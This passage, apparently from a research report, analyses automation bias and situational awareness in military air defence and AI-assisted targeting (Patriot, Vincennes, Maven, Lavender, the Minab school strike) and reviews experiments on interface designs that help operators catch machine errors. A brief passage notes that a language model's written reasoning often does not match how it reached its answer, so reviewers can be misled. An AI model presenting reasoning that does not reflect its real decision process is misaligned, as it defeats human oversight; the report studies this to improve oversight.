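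The crews in all three shootdowns lost situational awareness, but in different ways. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked information at the first level, perception, because they could not see the wider airspace. For the second level, comprehension, they relied on the computer's symbol to identify the track. The Vincennes crew had the necessary facts in their system but did not combine them into a correct understanding. As a result, both crews also failed at the third level, projection, and expected an attack that was not coming. In the F/A-18 case, the director failed to predict what the Patriot system itself would do.

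Time pressure made it hard for both crews to recover from their mistakes. The Patriot crew had about a minute and almost nobody to ask. The Vincennes crew had about four minutes but were also dealing with the speedboats. They had more data than they could easily process, so another data feed might not have helped.

### How much of the difference is culture?

CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) compares how the Army uses Patriot with how the Navy uses Aegis. It describes the Army as relying more on the system and the Navy as relying more on the human, although the two systems do similar jobs. On this view, how an organisation trains people and assigns authority affects automation bias as much as the technology does.

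There is strong evidence that the Army taught Patriot crews to trust the system. The British inquiry, the Defense Science Board and Hawley all report this, and the Board adds that the operating procedure was largely automatic. That procedure suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile.

But the shootdowns are poor evidence that culture explains the difference. The Patriot crews had wrong classifications to accept and the Vincennes crew had correct data to override, so neither case shows what the other service's crew would have done in the same situation. A Navy crew might also have fired on the Tornado if it had received no transponder signal, lacked a wider air picture and had one minute to decide. To compare the cultures fairly, researchers would need to give crews from both services the same mix of right and wrong classifications,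 the same information and the same amount of time.

The mission also affects how much control people can keep. Hawley severely criticises the Army's practice, but he still thinks a large missile attack requires a high degree of automation, because people could be overwhelmed if they insist on controlling each engagement. Some of the Army's trust in automation was therefore a response to the threat it expected. Its mistake was to keep the same habits when many friendly aircraft were flying.

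A recent accident suggests that the Navy's practice is not enough protection either. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US F/A-18s over the Red Sea, hitting one, whose crew ejected. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the Navy's investigation concluded that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that the team in the ship's command centre could not help the captain regain it. The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports that the investigation also cited a lack of joint training between the cruiser and its carrier group. Low awareness could lead a crew to accept a wrong identification or to override a right one, so this finding alone does not show which happened.

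### What a few accidents cannot show

Whether Patriot's record in 2003 looks excellent or terrible depends on whether one counts only its engagements with missiles or also its shootdowns of friendly aircraft. According to the Defense Science Board, crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. None of those missiles caused damage or deaths. If the two shootdowns are included, two of 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. Ding gives 25 per cent, or three out of 12, but this includes an incident in which an American F-16 attacked a Patriot battery and the battery did not fire.

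Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, so Patriot shot down roughly one in 20,500. Both this figure and the 18 per cent are correct, because when friendly flights outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1, even a very rare mistake can account for a large share of the shots. To keep friendly aircraft to 1 per cent of engagements while stopping nine real missiles, crews could mistakenly shoot down no more than about one flight in 450,000.

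Two events are also too few to give a precise rate. If mistaken shootdowns happen independently at a constant rate, two in 41,000 flights is consistent with a rate anywhere from about one in 170,000 to one in 5,700. That assumption is doubtful because both shootdowns happened in the same war, with the same equipment and similar training. For the Vincennes, there is no count of how often other Aegis crews correctly held fire when an airliner approached.

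The accidents show how a human check can fail, but not how often it does. The most important missing number is how many of the machine's mistakes crews caught. If Patriot misclassified only two friendly aircraft in 2003, and crews fired both times, the human check failed every time. If it misclassified 200 and crews stopped it 198 times, the check failed once in 100. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses in the 1991 war, which suggests that some errors did not end in a shootdown, but nobody seems to have published a count.

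Inquiries have their own biases. Investigators know the outcome, so warnings may seem much more obvious to them than they were at the time. Ding adds that military officers staff most boards of inquiry and tend to avoid implicating the senior officials who bought the system. The Vincennes inquiry's report refers to the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA, the company that developed Aegis.

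## What is known about AI-assisted targeting in Gaza, Somalia and Iran?

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to judge one aircraft, and the Vincennes crew had about four. A targeting staff that uses AI works through a long list of possible targets, many of which are buildings and won't move. Several people may check a target before a strike, and the time pressure comes mostly from the length of the list. Reporters and monitoring groups have learned roughly how fast this work went in some recent wars, but much less about what the people who approved the targets knew.

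### How a target moves through the system

The US military's Project Maven is the best-documented example. It began as software that finds vehicles, people and other objects in drone footage. The military now usually runs it inside the Maven Smart System, a platform from Palantir that shows images, radar and text on one display.

The best-known figures on Maven's speed come from Vice Admiral Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery. He said that a team of 20 using Maven had outperformed the 2,000-strong targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq invasion, according to *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), an investigation by Airwars, a group that records civilian deaths. The claim is hard to assess without knowing whether it takes accuracy into account, because a small team could produce more targets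 and also get more of them wrong.

Whitworth also said that the system could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. But 1,000 an hour is a capacity, and no public evidence shows that the team worked at that rate in a war.

People check different things at different steps:

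| Step | What software can do | What people should check | An error they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Mark vehicles and buildings in images | Whether the image shows what the label says | Something the software did not mark |
| Identifying | Link a site to database records and other intelligence | Whether the records are current and match recent images | A record that was true ten years ago |
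| Nominating | Rank targets and propose strikes | Military value, legality and expected harm to civilians | A harm estimate for the wrong kind of building |
| Assessing | Compare images from before and after the strike | Whether the weapon hit, and what it hit | A precise hit on the wrong building |

Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue from the Israeli case, in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, that AI decision support is now used in the steps that determine which targets a commander sees. They reject the common view that such systems merely help people decide. An officer at the end of the chain can refuse a target, but she depends on the people earlier in the chain for the reasons to do so.

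For fixed targets in the Middle East, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) supplies much of the data, and officers at US Central Command (CENTCOM) are responsible for checking the data. Intelligence officers should compare old data with imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), according to The New York Times (2026). Each of the three organisations could assume that another has done the checking.

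Unchecked assumptions caused targeting errors long before AI. In 1999, the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the strike killed three Chinese citizens. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, says that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions nobody challenged. He warns that AI which simply copies existing procedures can make the same errors faster.

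### What would count as lost awareness

When someone approves a wrong target, at least four explanations are possible, and they can look the same from outside:

| Explanation | What the person knew | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost awareness | She had evidence that the target was wrong, but did not open it or take it in | Logs of what she opened and for how long, and an early interview |
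| Bad data | Everything within her reach supported the target | The records and images as they stood that day |
| Permissive rules | She knew the target was doubtful, but the rules allowed the strike | The rules on certainty and civilian deaths |
| Deliberate choice | A commander knew of the problem and went ahead | Warnings, replies and orders |

More than one of these can be true of the same strike. For example, a commander might waive a check to save time and leave a reviewer with bad data.

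The US military may not have a record of whether AI played a part in a particular strike. In February 2024 it struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and CENTCOM's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped find them. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When Airwars and The Independent asked about the strike, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had played a part, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it was one of the strikes the technology officer had described.

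Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and reports that the assessments have not examined the technology used to select targets. The NGA now puts a standard notice on AI-generated intelligence products. The notice could help investigators trace the use of AI, but it would not show whether a reviewer had looked at anything besides the AI product.

### Gaza: seconds per name

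Israel used at least two AI systems to find targets in Gaza. The Gospel proposed targets so quickly that Israeli officers compared it to a "mass assassination factory". Lavender identified people by their apparent links to Hamas and at one stage listed 37,000 of them.

Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from an April 2024 article by Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". According to Abraham, the check was mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Because Hamas's military wing has no women, this could catch a woman marked by mistake, but it could not distinguish a fighter from a male relative who had borrowed his phone.

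The Israeli military denied this account. In a statement to The Guardian that month, it said it did not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said military directives required analysts to examine each target independently.

Both accounts could be true, since the directive sets out what analysts should do and the officer described what he did. Analysts may have ignored the directive or treated the 20-second check as enough to satisfy it. Logs of how long analysts spent on each name and which other sources they opened could settle the matter, but Israel has not published any.

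The length of the list does not by itself explain such short checks. Twenty reviewers working eight-hour days could spend 20 minutes on each of 37,000 names and finish in about 77 days. At 20 seconds per name, they would need little more than one day. Commanders who wanted targets immediately might not have accepted the longer wait, but they would then have been choosing to accept less certainty to save time.

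Commanders also set the threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative, and Abraham's sources said that the number of names depended on it. They said that when commanders defined the term broadly, the system also picked out police and civil defence workers. Suppose a strict threshold produces 10,000 names, of which 95 per cent are right, and a looser one adds another 10,000, of which 70 per cent are right. With the same software and reviewers, the number of wrong names rises from 500 to 3,500.

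Abraham also reported that the military checked a sample of Lavender's results, found them about 90 per cent accurate, and then approved the system for wide use. If that is right, commanders knew that about one name in ten was wrong. A New York Times investigation published in December 2024 put more weight on the rules for approving strikes. It reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk, even when the target was an ordinary fighter.

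Permissive rules and deliberate choice explain much of the reported conduct, even if no one lost situational awareness. Even the officer who called himself a stamp of approval knew that his check added nothing. He may have had very little awareness of the person on his screen, but the procedure seems to have caused this, rather than misplaced trust in the AI that he could have corrected by paying attention. This helps reconcile his account with the experiments that found Israeli personnel wary of AI, since an officer can doubt a machine and still follow a procedure that gives him 20 seconds to check a target.

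### Somalia: more strikes and more deaths

Somalia offers something the other two cases lack, which is a comparison over time. The US military introduced Maven there in December 2017, after more than a decade of covert operations. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for Airwars and The Intercept, used Airwars' records to examine what happened to civilians before and after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts, from which the last row follows:

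| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The number of strikes rose 2.4-fold, and the minimum number of civilian deaths rose 3.2-fold. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. Roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths therefore came from the larger number of strikes, and the other 19 from strikes that were deadlier on average.

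The second part is the weaker finding, but it matters more for the question of awareness, because careless checking should make each strike more dangerous. The fractions in the table correspond to about 9 harmful strikes out of 64 before Maven and at least 31 out of 153 after. If the later count was exactly 31, a difference at least this large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time even if the underlying risk had not changed.

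The records are also uncertain. Airwars' database combines official statements with news reports, social media posts and military documents, so it can reveal deaths that the military does not admit (The Intercept, 2020). Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American operations have killed between 91 and 167 civilians since 2007, while the US military acknowledges 5. But several armed forces carry out strikes in Somalia, and New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that broad criteria can lead researchers to count another country's strike as American.

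The main problem is that the strike rules changed at almost the same time as the technology. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The administration loosened that standard and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Any of these changes could have increased strikes and civilian deaths even without AI.

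Weak intelligence on the ground may have contributed too. The Nation's *Death From Above* cites a senior Somali security official who said there was not enough intelligence to justify the strikes.

Later figures also suggest that policy strongly influences the pace of strikes. The US carried out 48 strikes in Somalia during Biden's presidency and at least 207 in Trump's second term by July 2026, according to Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026). Maven was spreading through the US armed forces during the Biden years, so the technology does not raise the number of strikes under every president.

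Shabibi acknowledges these other causes, and also that the Pentagon's secrecy about which strikes used AI makes firm conclusions nearly impossible. Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is a fair challenge to people who advertise those benefits, but the same data cannot show that Maven increased harm.

A better comparison would use three periods: before the rules changed, after they changed but before Maven arrived, and after both. The middle period lasted only months, so it might contain too few strikes to be useful. Comparing similar strikes made with and without Maven under the same rules would be better still, but only the military could do that, if it kept the records.

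Early Maven may also be a poor test of over-reliance. Its first models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10 per cent, although these figures are not specific to Somalia. Operators who saw the system fail that often would have had good reason to check its output, whereas the complacency that most worries researchers develops after a long run of success.

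During the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State near the village of Barisha in Syria, most US surveillance was focused on his compound. Shabibi reports that the AI system Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third. The survivor said all three were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim of civilian harm.

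If the survivor is right, the software improved perception, the first level of situational awareness, and the mistake came at the second level, comprehension. The commander learned that a vehicle was there but misjudged who was in it. Much would depend on whether the display showed only "vehicle" or suggested a threat, and on how long the commander had to look. A second Pentagon review might answer those questions, but its results have never been released.

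### Iran: the Minab school

The US and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026. With Maven's help, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to O'Connor.

These totals do not measure how long anyone spent checking a target. Over 24 hours, a team with 20 people on duty at all times would have had 29 minutes of staff time for each of 1,000 targets, and one with 2,000 would have had 48 hours. Nobody has published how many people worked on the list, and they could have checked many of the sites months before the war. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, tells O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window for review, but this is his expert judgement, not a measurement.

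On the first day, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults. The school stood next to an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base and had once been part of it.

Public evidence strongly suggests that the US was responsible for the strike on the school. The New York Times verified a video of a Tomahawk missile hitting the base beside it, and no other country in the war uses Tomahawks. The newspaper's analysis of satellite images also showed that a fence had separated the school from the base since some time between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers had gone, and the school had three public entrances, a sports field painted on asphalt, and blue and pink walls. Someone who compared the target record with a recent image could have seen that the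 record was probably wrong.

The account of what went wrong inside the military depends on unnamed officials briefed on a preliminary inquiry. They told the Times in March that DIA data had labelled the school a military target and that CENTCOM officers had used those data to set the coordinates. The officials did not know why nobody had verified the label.

In July, sources told CNN that senior commanders had received warnings about the age of the target data. They said the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted", according to *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026). Two of the sources said the commanders went ahead for the sake of "expediency", according to *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen).

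It is unclear whether AI contributed to the error. Officials who spoke to the Times in March thought new technology was unlikely to have caused it. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review who said over-reliance on AI had contributed, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's report, but its headline overstates the finding, since the officials named AI as only one of several causes.

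Anthropic's language model Claude was used with Maven to pick out points of interest for intelligence officers. According to Amnesty International USA, the company's chief executive said in an interview that he did not know whether or how the military had used Claude to select targets in Iran.

The officials' accounts from March and September can both be true. The error could have come from an old record, and people could also have relied too much on the software if its polished display led them to skip checking that record against a recent image.

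If CNN's sources are right, deliberate choice explains the strike better than lost awareness does. The commanders knew that the database was out of date and accepted the risk to have targets ready for the start of the war. Without re-vetting, they may still not have known that this building was a school. The officers who handled the target further down the chain may never have seen the warnings. In their case, the explanation could be bad data, or lost awareness if a recent image was available and they did not look at it.

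Truthdig's *Release the Minab Report*, an opinion article, suggests that either the targeting was oddly inconsistent or someone meant to hit the school, because a clinic that had opened in the same complex barely a year earlier escaped damage. Another possible explanation is that an old database listed the school's building as part of the base and had no entry for the clinic. The clinic could then have been spared without anyone having current information.

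Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require. That argument does not depend on whether AI was involved.

### The findings that remain secret

The Pentagon has investigated Minab but had not released its findings by 26 November 2026, nine months after the strike. Cohen said that the investigating officer, who came from outside CENTCOM, submitted a report to the command in April. A US official attributed the delay to the need to examine failures going back years. In July, Reuters reported that lawmakers were demanding the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). A bipartisan group of senators also moved to freeze 75 per cent of the defence secretary's travel budget until Congress receives the full investigations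 into civilian harm.

Within two weeks of the strike, members of Congress asked in a letter quoted by Common Dreams whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified the target. The answers are still not public.

The military also had not completed its usual analysis of the strike by early July. It normally assesses an important strike in three stages. In the last stage, analysts, typically from the DIA, review all the relevant intelligence. Cohen's sources said that commanders had not ordered this stage for Minab. The US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace it. But CENTCOM had restricted the investigation's interviews to a handful of officers, so others could not learn from them while its forces were still choosing targets in Iran.

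It is hard to tell how often the system fails from a single known error among 13,000 targets, because nobody outside the military knows how many other targets were wrong. Lewis considers this the biggest risk. A military cannot tell whether its AI tools are making things better or worse without checking the results afterwards.

At a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The notice for what appears to be the same hearing, Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none representing the Pentagon or Palantir. The witnesses could therefore explain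 the danger but not say what the people who approved the school as a target had seen. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, were still setting out what lawmakers should ask the Pentagon about AI targeting.

### The danger of scale when every target is lawful

Shereshevsky argues that AI could make war much more destructive even if every target is correct, every reviewer is fully aware of what she is approving, and every strike is lawful. The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but do not require them. In the past, armies attacked far fewer targets than the law allowed, partly because they could not find them all. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany call this gap a form of restraint and argue that AI is closing it.

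The rule of proportionality offers limited protection because it applies to one attack at a time. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. If lawful strikes killed one civilian for every ten targets on average, strikes on the analysts' 100 targets a year in Shereshevsky's example would kill about 10 civilians a year. Strikes on the AI's 50 targets a day would kill about 1,800 a year. A lawyer reviewing each strike separately could approve all of them in both cases.

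Each reviewer may understand the building on her screen while nobody keeps track of what the strikes are doing to the city as a whole. This is also a problem of situational awareness, but better checks of each target would not solve it.

Supporters of faster targeting could reply that hitting more targets early may shorten a war and save lives overall. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to deterring wars and to protecting civilians when they happen. By July, the head of CENTCOM had reportedly said that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet the fighting was still going on in November. Feldstein thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. This one war cannot show whether faster targeting helps, since it might have gone no better at a slower pace.

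A stronger objection is that armies can carry out strikes on a destructive scale without AI. The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows that a rich country can employ 2,000 people to find targets, and Somalia shows how quickly strikes can increase when a government changes its rules. Shereshevsky accepts that nobody knows whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without AI, or would attack as many targets as their staff could find.

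The argument from scale is most convincing for the least valuable targets. An army usually attacks the most valuable targets first, so the military advantage of each further strike tends to fall, while the danger to people living nearby may not. Reviewers who applied the proportionality rule strictly would then reject more targets as the list grew. Shereshevsky and Shany suggest making these decisions less dependent on individual judgement, for example by allowing AI-assisted strikes that endanger civilians only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky concedes that defining a high-value target would be hard, and that the defending side might respond by hiding more fighters among civilians.

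## Can the design of the interface keep operators able to catch errors?

Interface design can make errors easier to see, but this helps only if operators have the time and authority to act on them. A better screen would have done little for the Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each name. It might have helped the people who reviewed the school in Minab if it had shown a recent satellite image next to the old database record.

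A good design should raise the share of the machine's errors that people catch, even under a deadline. Few experiments test error-catching under time pressure. Many measure overall accuracy, which can rise simply because people accept more correct advice, and many let participants take as long as they like.

### Directing attention

People miss many changes on a busy screen. *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) cites an experiment by Durlach in which people noticed 79 per cent of the changes in icons' positions on a command map, but only 37 per cent when something distracting, such as a closing window, happened at the same moment. An interface that tracks the operator's eyes can detect when she has not looked at a change and alert her to it.

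Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, tested an on-screen aid with 25 military students. Each student commanded a simulated mission to protect a convoy, using drones and air strikes, with the information spread over four large screens. The aid gave a cue only if the student did not look within three seconds at a critical change, such as the loss of a drone. Either a message appeared, or part of the main screen changed colour or blinked. Each student did one mission with the aid and one without.

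Students scored higher with the aid (p = 0.013) on a scale that combined the convoy's condition, the time taken and the number of late air strikes they reported. But the gain was significant only for students who did the mission without the aid first (p < 0.001). Those who started with the aid scored about the same both times (p = 0.77).

Practice could explain this difference. Suppose the aid adds 10 points and practice from the first mission adds 10. Students who get the aid second would improve by 20 points, while students who get it first would score the same on both missions. So the results are consistent with a real benefit from the aid, but 25 people are too few to say how large it is.

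The aid did not make students significantly faster at their first decision after an interruption. For complex decisions, the median time was 7 seconds with the aid and 11 without, and for simple ones it was 5 with the aid and 4 without. Afterwards, 88 per cent of the students said they had not noticed the cues. Jei and colleagues take this as a sign that the aid was unobtrusive, but it also leaves some doubt about how the cues could have helped.

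A commander facing another screen can miss a visual cue, so for a second experiment in *Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR*, Jei, Armstrong and Sasangohar (2026) added a beep and a spoken message. Thirty-five students scored about 9 points out of 100 higher with sound and visual cues than with visual cues alone (p = 0.049), although the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 18 points. The experiment included no mission without cues for comparison. The researchers also chose their statistical model by adding and removing variables until it fitted well, which tends to make results look more certain than they are.

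Neither experiment measured whether students caught a machine's errors. The cues drew attention to events that the designers had already defined as critical. A similar aid could alert the air-defence operator that she had not looked at a new track labelled hostile, but it could not alert her that the label was wrong. An eye tracker also cannot detect whether someone understands what they are looking at. The 11 students in the life-support simulation who opened every reading and still followed the wrong diagnosis would have counted as attentive.

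The operator may also start to rely on the aid. If the screen blinks whenever she misses something important, she has less reason to scan it herself and may miss an event the designers did not anticipate, in which case the aid would have caused the kind of omission error it was meant to prevent. Conklin and colleagues see a similar risk in their submarine design, which hides low-value alerts from a busy sailor and could lead the sailor to approve whatever the software does without checking. They propose having the sailor review a sample of the hidden alerts from time to time.

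### Explaining the machine's answer

The routine-failure trade-off seems to force designers to choose between good results while the automation works and good results when it fails. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) asks whether transparency could offer a "free lunch" by avoiding that choice. People may lose awareness of the situation because they no longer choose the actions themselves and so remember less. Designers could fix that only by giving work back to people, which would sacrifice some of the benefit of automation. But people may also lose awareness because they can't see what the machine is doing and why, which a better display could fix while the machine went on doing the work.

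Wickens supports this with results from 48 people with air traffic control experience, who used software that recommended manoeuvres to keep aircraft apart. After a long run of good advice, the software recommended a manoeuvre that would have sent an aircraft into conflict with another. Half of the participants had an extra display that showed the aircraft from the side, with their altitudes. The usual radar map shows them from above, which makes vertical conflicts hard to see.

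People with the side view coped much better with this first failure. They also scored higher on SAGAT questions and did slightly better when the advice was right. This is some of the best evidence for any design because it covers an unexpected error, awareness and routine performance. Wickens acknowledges that the full experiment, which would also include a lower degree of automation, has not been done.

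However, the side view let controllers see the other aircraft for themselves rather than explaining the machine's reasons. Wickens counts both raw data and explanations as transparency, but they help in different ways.

Explanations in words have done worse. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), a study partly from the US Army Research Laboratory, 320 people judged from a short profile whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an older language model that was right about 70 per cent of the time. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

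The explanations did not significantly change how often people were right (p = 0.44), but they made people follow the AI more, and this increase was clearest for neutral explanations. Much of the increase came from cases in which the AI's prediction was wrong. This last finding is from an exploratory analysis and is less certain than the others, but it would explain why people relied on the AI more without getting better results.

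The most persuasive explanations also slowed people down. The delay was longer than Marusich and colleagues measured, because the explanation appeared word by word and their timer started only once it was complete. An operator with 48 seconds would have to use some of that time to read the explanation.

An explanation may mislead people because it gives only the reasons for the machine's answer. The explanation for a "hostile" label could be that the aircraft is fast, is heading for the base and has not answered the transponder query. All of this is true of the pilot with the electrical fault. The explanation therefore gives the operator three accurate reasons to fire and leaves out the radio message, which the software never had.

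Longer explanations are not necessarily easier to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found, in three user studies of an AI agent that carries out tasks on a computer, that people missed small but consequential errors when they had a long record of the agent's steps. Conklin and colleagues add that the reasoning a language model writes out often does not match the computation that produced its answer. A reviewer could therefore judge the written reasoning sound even when it had little to do with the machine's choice.

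Some of the evidence is positive. In Tatasciore and Loft's experiment, transparency helped people even under a 12-second deadline. More detail made Israeli personnel more willing to accept an AI's information, whether or not they were right to.

### Making people think first

Some designs, called cognitive forcing functions, deliberately make advice slower or harder to accept. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and requiring doctors to consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

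*To Trust or to Think* (2021) describes a test with 199 people recruited online. They looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient that had the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI, which identified that ingredient correctly 75 per cent of the time, suggested replacements. In the ordinary design, the suggestion and an explanation appeared at once. In the forcing designs, people had to click to see the suggestion, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds.

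| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing step more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that people corrected, but people with no AI still did far better on the same questions. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly.

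The forcing step also did not significantly improve accuracy overall. The averages imply that, when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72 per cent of the time with the ordinary design and 67 per cent with a forcing step. If that difference is real, the step gains 19 percentage points when the AI is wrong and loses 5 when it is right. With *e* as the AI's error rate, the two balance when

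$$19e = 5(1-e), \quad \text{so } e \approx 0.21$$

If the software is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the forcing step would then be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer were more than five times as bad as losing a right one. That could easily be true of a strike on a building but is less clear in air defence. The 5-point loss is a rough estimate, and trained reviewers might lose less.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary one (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs that they liked and trusted least. The forcing steps mostly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work, but those were also the people who disliked the steps. A unit that chose its software based on operators' preferences might therefore reject the version that helped them catch more errors.

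*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reports an experiment in which about 400 people answered logic questions from a law school entrance test, saw advice from a language model and then answered again. Half of the advice was wrong. One group saw a standing reminder to verify the advice. Another saw the model's least certain words highlighted in red or pink. A third saw the model's reasoning but had to work out its answer themselves.

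| Logic questions on which people first disagreed with the advice | Followed wrong advice | Followed right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 56% | 66% |
| Reminder to verify | 44% | 71% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 52% |
| Answer withheld | 37% | 58% |

Highlighting and withholding the answer each significantly reduced the share of wrong advice that people followed. Both also seem to have made people follow less of the right advice, although those drops were not significant. In a second task, estimating the number of objects in a picture, withholding the answer significantly reduced the use of good advice. People also took much longer when they had to work out the answer themselves, and in the estimation task this nearly doubled the time they spent on the advice relative to their first answer. All three designs made people rate the advice as less helpful.

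The most surprising result is that the reminder seemed to reduce both kinds of mistake and added almost no time. But each person answered only two questions of each kind, and the reminder did not significantly improve the estimates. An operator who sees the same sentence under forty labels a shift will probably stop reading it.

The cadets at West Point also had to answer first, and Kahn and colleagues reminded them of their answer before asking whether they wanted to change it. This may partly explain why the cadets so rarely followed wrong advice. A console that shows "hostile" as soon as the track appears gives operators no chance to make their own judgment first, so they may follow wrong advice more often than the cadets did.

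Whether forcing works under a deadline depends on what the operator is made to do. For the targeting unit with two reviewers, a 30-second wait before each decision would use up a quarter of their time at 60 recommendations an hour. At 600 an hour, the waits would add up to five hours of reviewing time every hour, and the two reviewers have only two hours between them. The air-defence operator would have 18 seconds left after such a wait. Asking her to press "friendly", "hostile" or "unsure" before the label appears might take only a few seconds, and would make her think about the radio message first.

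A system could also lock the approval button until the reviewer had opened the evidence, although the reviewer could still look at it without taking it in. *To Trust or to Think* suggests using such forcing steps only in the small share of cases where they are likely to help most. A targeting system might require a second look when records are old or a site is near a school, and let the rest through faster. But someone has to predict which cases are risky, and reviewers might be less careful when the system did not require a second look.

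### Shifting tasks between person and machine

The degree of automation can change over time. In adaptive automation, the system decides when to take over a task or hand it back, while in adaptable automation the person decides. Both aim to help people when they are overloaded and keep them involved the rest of the time.

An adaptive system can use an event, such as an incoming missile, as its trigger, but then designers have to anticipate every event that matters. It can also respond to changes in the operator's performance or in signals from her body, such as heart rate. Conklin and colleagues report that laboratory systems can estimate mental load with more than 90 per cent accuracy, but these systems depend on body-worn sensors and eye trackers that would be impractical on a submarine.

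Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser tested automation triggered by the operator's performance. In five-minute missions, 16 people identified targets from a drone, directed a ground robot, answered radio calls and watched a map for icons that moved. In the fixed condition, software always took over identifying the targets halfway through the mission. In the adaptive condition, it did so only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the map changes so far.

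| Second half of the mission | By hand | Fixed automation | Adaptive automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload, as people rated it (out of 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

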